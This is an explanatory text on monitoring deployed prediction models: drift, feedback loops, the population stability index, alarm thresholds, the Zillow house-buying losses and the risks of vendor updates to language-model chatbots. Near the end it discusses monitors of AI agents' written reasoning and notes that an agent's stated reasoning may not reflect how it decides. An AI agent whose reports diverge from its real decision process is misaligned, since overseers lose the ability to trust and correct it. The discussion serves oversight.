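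| How inputs relate to outcomes | Rents rise, so the same income supports less debt | Defaults among people with the same score |
| The model | A supplier updates the software that calculates the score | Different scores for the same old cases |
| The use | Staff set credit limits from a score meant for yes-or-no decisions | Records of who requests scores and why |

Drift usually means a change in a model's inputs or in how they relate to outcomes. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* reports that early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a widely used sepsis model began to raise more alarms, which probably disrupted care.

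### How much deployed models get worse

*A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) cites studies suggesting that over 90% of AI models can get worse with time. That figure doesn't measure how much worse they get, and the loss is sometimes small. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* reports that when a hospital used a model on live cases to predict deaths after surgery, the model's AUROC fell significantly but only modestly. Some of that drop may not be due to time, because the live cases also involved different kinds of patients from those in the original data.

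The choice of measure can hide a model's deterioration. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model trained on emergency patients from 2016 and 2017 on patients from 2018 to 2023. Its AUROC was 0.860 on the training data and averaged 0.875 over the six later years, so monitoring AUROC alone would have suggested an improvement. But its average daily error in predicting how many beds the hospital would need rose from 0.04 to 7.42. AUROC measures only how well the model ranks patients, whereas a bed forecast adds up their predicted probabilities and is wrong if they are all slightly too high. The starting error of 0.04 makes the model look better than it was, since most models get the total nearly right on their own training data, but an error of seven beds a day still matters for staffing the wards.

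Retraining every six months raised the average AUROC to 0.893. Retraining every three months gave 0.892, so the more frequent schedule did not improve AUROC further.

### How using a model spoils the evidence about it

Prompt treatment can make a correct alarm look false, as in the sepsis studies. Suppose a hospital model flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would deteriorate without treatment, and staff prevent 30 of those cases. The model's positive predictive value then seems to drop from 40% to 10%. If the developer retrains the model on these records, it will treat the warning signs as fairly harmless, as the pneumonia model did with asthma.

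The lender has a different problem, because it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. In the original test, the model flagged 150 of 1,000 borrowers, and 90 of those repaid. Once the lender refuses everyone the model flags, it sees only the other 850 loans and their 40 defaults, a default rate of 4.7%. If the model started to refuse 200 good borrowers instead of 90, the default rate would rise to 5.4%, but the lender could not detect the extra 110 mistakes from its repayment records.

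The lender can get this evidence back by approving a random 10% of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. After 10,000 applications it would have made about 150 such loans, enough to measure the positive predictive value to within 8 percentage points. If that value is still 40%, about 60 of the loans will default, so the lender should keep them small to limit the harm to borrowers and itself. Loans that officers approve after overruling the model are a poor substitute, because the officers pick the applicants who look best.

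A hospital can't easily withhold warnings at random, but it can record what staff did after each warning and have doctors review the notes.

### What to record and who watches it

Regulators leave most monitoring after approval to the deployer. Okunola's *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* reports that American and European authorities encourage monitoring of medical models but don't specify how to detect a fall in performance.

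The lender first needs a log of every case. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a hospital system that records the inputs, output, time, model version and clinician's response for each one. The lender needs the version number to tell whether a jump in refusals came from a change in the applicants or in the software. It should also store the final decision separately from the model's recommendation, with the reason for any difference.

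The lender can then choose measures that become available at different times:

| Measure | Available after | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for 200 stored applications | Minutes | Any score changes | The IT manager restores the old version |
| Mix of applicants and share flagged | A week | A shift too large to be chance | An analyst finds the cause |
| Borrowers who miss a payment within three months | Three months | 29 or more in 500 | The validator investigates |
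| The same | Three months | 34 or more in 500 | Loan officers take over all refusals |
| Error rates for each group | A year or more | The upper bound for salaried applicants passes 15% | The validator retests the model |

The two triggers for missed payments show the trade-off in setting a threshold. If 4% of borrowers normally miss an early payment, a month's 500 loans will include 20 such borrowers on average. While that rate holds, a threshold of 29 has about a 30% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year, compared with about 3% for a threshold of 34. But if the true rate rises to 6%, the lower threshold detects the increase in about 60% of months and the higher one in only 25%. It therefore makes sense to attach a low-effort response to the lower threshold and a drastic one to the higher.

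Each response needs a named person with the authority to carry it out. When the model comes from a vendor, the contract has to divide the work between vendor and deployer. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) assigns developers the tracking of drift and system stability, and assigns adopting organisations the job of checking that the model is safe in their own workflow. The deployer can't rely on the vendor to do its share, since some vendors don't monitor local performance at all.

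### The population stability index

Checks on inputs give the earliest warning because they don't require outcomes. Banks often use the population stability index (PSI), which compares the current share of cases in each of several bins (actual) with the share in a reference sample (expected):

PSI = Σ (actual − expected) × ln(actual/expected)

Suppose half of the lender's test borrowers had low incomes, 30% had middling ones and 20% had high ones, and the mix has since changed:

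| Income | Expected | Actual | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln(0.8) = 0.022 |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(1.5) = 0.041 |
| PSI | | | 0.06 |

By convention, analysts treat a PSI below 0.1 as stable, 0.1 to 0.25 as worth a look and anything higher as a serious shift. These cut-offs don't account for sample size or the harm a shift might do. Even if nothing has changed, the index averages roughly the number of bins minus one, multiplied by (1/n + 1/m), where n and m are the sizes of the two samples. With ten bins, a reference sample of 7,000 and one region's 100 applicants a month, the average is 0.09, and chance alone will push the index above 0.1 in about one month in three. With 10,000 applicants a month, a PSI of 0.06 still counts as stable, but it is far too large to be chance.

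The index can also miss harmful change. If the share of self-employed applicants, the group the lender knows least about, doubles from 5% to 10%, the PSI is only 0.04. In a recession, defaults could double while the PSI stays at zero because the mix of incomes hasn't changed.

Monitoring can also flag harmless changes. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, uses a model to decide which chronically ill patients nurses should contact first. In mid-2023 its monitoring detected a shift in the recorded values of one blood test. Analysts reran the model on dates up to September 2024, with and without a correction for the shift. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) concludes that a shift in a more important input could have affected the final score, which implies that this one had little effect. The same comparison would be useful for any flagged input, because it shows how many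 decisions the shift has changed.

A deployer that bought its model may not have the training data to use as a reference. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) instead uses a portion of the deployment data on which the model performs as expected. This works only if somebody has checked the model's performance on those cases. Otherwise, the reference may already include the fault that monitoring is meant to detect.

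### Repairing, retesting and switching off

When a threshold is crossed and the cause turns out to be real, *Emerging technologies for early risk stratification and precision management* recommends starting with simple corrections to the model's probabilities and moving to partial or full retraining only if those aren't enough. If 13% of borrowers now default where the model predicts 10%, the lender could raise everyone's predicted odds by about a third. A predicted risk of 10% becomes 13%, and one of 40% becomes 47%. This correction leaves the ranking of borrowers unchanged, so it can't help if the model has begun to rank them badly.

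The validator has to test a retrained model on new cases, like any other repaired model. She should also retest a model when its use changes, even if every measure looks normal.

The lender can realistically switch the model off only if something can replace it. It could fall back on its readable challenger model or its loan officers, but it has to keep the challenger up to date and check that it has enough officers to handle a normal week's applications.

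### Zillow's exit from buying houses

Zillow, an American property website, started buying houses in 2018 to renovate and resell. It based its offers on pricing models and had to predict what each house would sell for several months later. In November 2021 it announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff (Zillow, 2021). It wrote down its stock of houses by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get. It had bought 9,680 houses in the previous quarter and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021).

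Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, told investors that the company had aimed to stay within 2% of breaking even on its houses. It made 5.76% in the second quarter of 2021 and expected to lose 5% to 7% in the fourth. The chief operating officer told a conference in September that a good part of the second-quarter profit came from rising house prices. That profit was nearly three times the limit, which meant that prices had moved much further than the company had planned for. A rule requiring a review after any breach, whether profit or loss, would have prompted one that summer.

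People disagree about how much the model was to blame. Barton blamed the forecasts, saying that errors in both directions had been much larger than the company had thought possible. He added that a shortage of labour and supplies had delayed renovations, so Zillow held houses for longer.

Shareholders who sued Zillow put more of the blame on managers. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2022), an order by the US District Court for the Western District of Washington, sets out their allegations. They said Zillow was missing its targets for buying houses, so it started "Project Ketchup", which raised offers to an average of 4% to 8% above what the model and the company's pricing analysts had indicated. They said it also paid contractors less, and many stopped taking its jobs. According to *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (2024), the shareholders said that purchases more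 than doubled in one quarter, and that Zillow attributed the increase to better pricing models and strong demand.

The court was summarising claims and had not ruled on whether they were true. In October 2026 Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million to settle the case, subject to the court's approval (Bishop, 2026, *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*).

Before the business failed, the economists Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020) offered another explanation in *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?*, arguing that companies struggle to trade assets that are hard to price. One of them, Tomasz Piskorski, later wrote for Columbia Business School that a valuation error just above 5% can be enough to attract sellers whose houses have problems or are overpriced. Suppose a model values 100 houses, each worth $300,000, and is 5% too high on half and 5% too low on the rest.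 Its average error is zero, but if the owners know what their houses are worth, only the 50 with offers of $315,000 will sell, and the company will overpay by $15,000 for each. At Zillow, only about 10% of serious sellers who asked for an offer accepted one.

The three accounts are compatible, and some of the evidence fits all of them. For example, Bank of America found that Zillow was listing its houses in Austin for 7% less on average than it had paid, according to Fortune (2021). The alleged markup of 4% to 8% is about as large as the expected loss, so if the shareholders were right, the managers' decisions could explain most of the loss. However, the shareholders also alleged that the model had earlier underestimated price rises, which supports Barton's claim that it erred in both directions. To separate the causes, a monitor would need the model's valuation, any markup and the eventual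 sale price for each house. It would also have to measure errors both on the houses bought and on all those valued.

Zillow couldn't stop its losses by switching off the model. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the following quarter, mainly on houses it had already agreed to buy.

### Why a fixed approval suits language models badly

The lender's chatbot can change without anyone deciding to change the model. The vendor may update the underlying language model, a manager may edit the chatbot's instructions, or someone may replace the leaflet it uses to answer questions about fees. If the chatbot can also take actions, such as moving a payment date, a change to the tool it uses for them can alter what it does. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, point out that a system a bank validated yesterday may run on different weights today, even if the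 bank has changed nothing.

A supplier's updates to a model can be hard to spot. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) describes an imaginary hedge fund whose supplier upgrades a language model. The fund's returns shift, but no alert goes off because no single component has broken. In the paper's LinkedIn poll, 88% of the finance professionals who responded reported no working governance framework for AI agents, though they chose to take part and may not be typical. Of 75 large US money managers that disclosed AI use in regulatory filings, 24 reported a formal governance policy.

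Version pinning, in which the vendor keeps the tested version of the model available, prevents surprise updates. The instructions, documents and tools can still change, so the lender has to record their versions too. Pinning also delays improvements, and it ends when the vendor retires the old model. The lender should therefore ask for enough notice to run the old and new versions on the same messages before it switches.

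The lender could use its 400 labelled emails as a fixed regression test, rerunning them after every model change and once a week in case the vendor makes a change without announcing it. It should count how many answers change as well as how many are right. If 20 right answers become wrong and 20 wrong ones become right, the total stays at 340 even though 40 answers have changed. The lender also needs to run the old version twice to see how many answers change by chance. If those two runs differ on 35 emails, 40 changes between versions are no cause for concern.

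Monitoring can be useless if it compares a system with the wrong baseline. Narayanan and Nagaraj simulated 17 agents and checked whether their written reasoning had drifted from approved examples. When they set the threshold in a common way, by comparing two halves of the approved examples, the monitor wrongly flagged about 90% of the highest-risk agents that hadn't changed. When they matched the calibration to the live test, it flagged every agent that had drifted and no others. This result comes only from simulated agents. Real agents' written reasoning may not reflect how they reach decisions, so steady reasoning is only weak evidence of steady behaviour.

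The method also requires at least 500 samples of reasoning for each high-risk agent. A person spending five minutes on each sample would need about 42 hours to check 500. When agents use one another's work, a failure can spread. In the simulation, one agent's failed validation automatically blocked the six agents that depended on it, directly or indirectly, and left the other ten running.

Human review of real conversations can find problems that no test covered. In medicine, *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework* says that checking a tool's past predictions by hand takes a prohibitive amount of time and expertise. Radiologists also often resist checking results as they work. The lender's task is easier. If the chatbot answers 20,000 messages a month and staff read a random 300 of them at three minutes each, the review takes 15 hours. By the rule of three, a sample of that size will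 very probably include at least one dangerous answer if 1% of answers are dangerous. A second language model could read all 20,000, but people would still have to check a sample of the answers it passes.

### What monitoring cannot catch

If one answer in 10,000 is dangerous, customers get about two a month, and the monthly sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including one. A failure that happens once in 100,000 answers will take five months on average to appear, and the lender may overlook it when it does. Monitoring can help the lender detect failures sooner, but it can't prevent the first one.

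Some errors don't show up in the monitoring figures, such as the false defaults that the lender's software records for people who switch banks. A customer who gets a wrong answer about fees may also pay too much without complaining. The lender can look for such errors by making refusals easy to appeal, rechecking a sample of default records every year and phoning a few customers who didn't complain.

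Even immediate detection comes too late when harm can't be undone. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, prove that in their model of AI agents, no amount of monitoring can replace prevention of such harm. The proof assumes that a reviewer can't intercept the action, so a deployer may be able to avoid this limit by changing the system. If the lender's agent could make payments, for example, the lender could hold each one for an hour before sending it, or cap the amount the agent can send.
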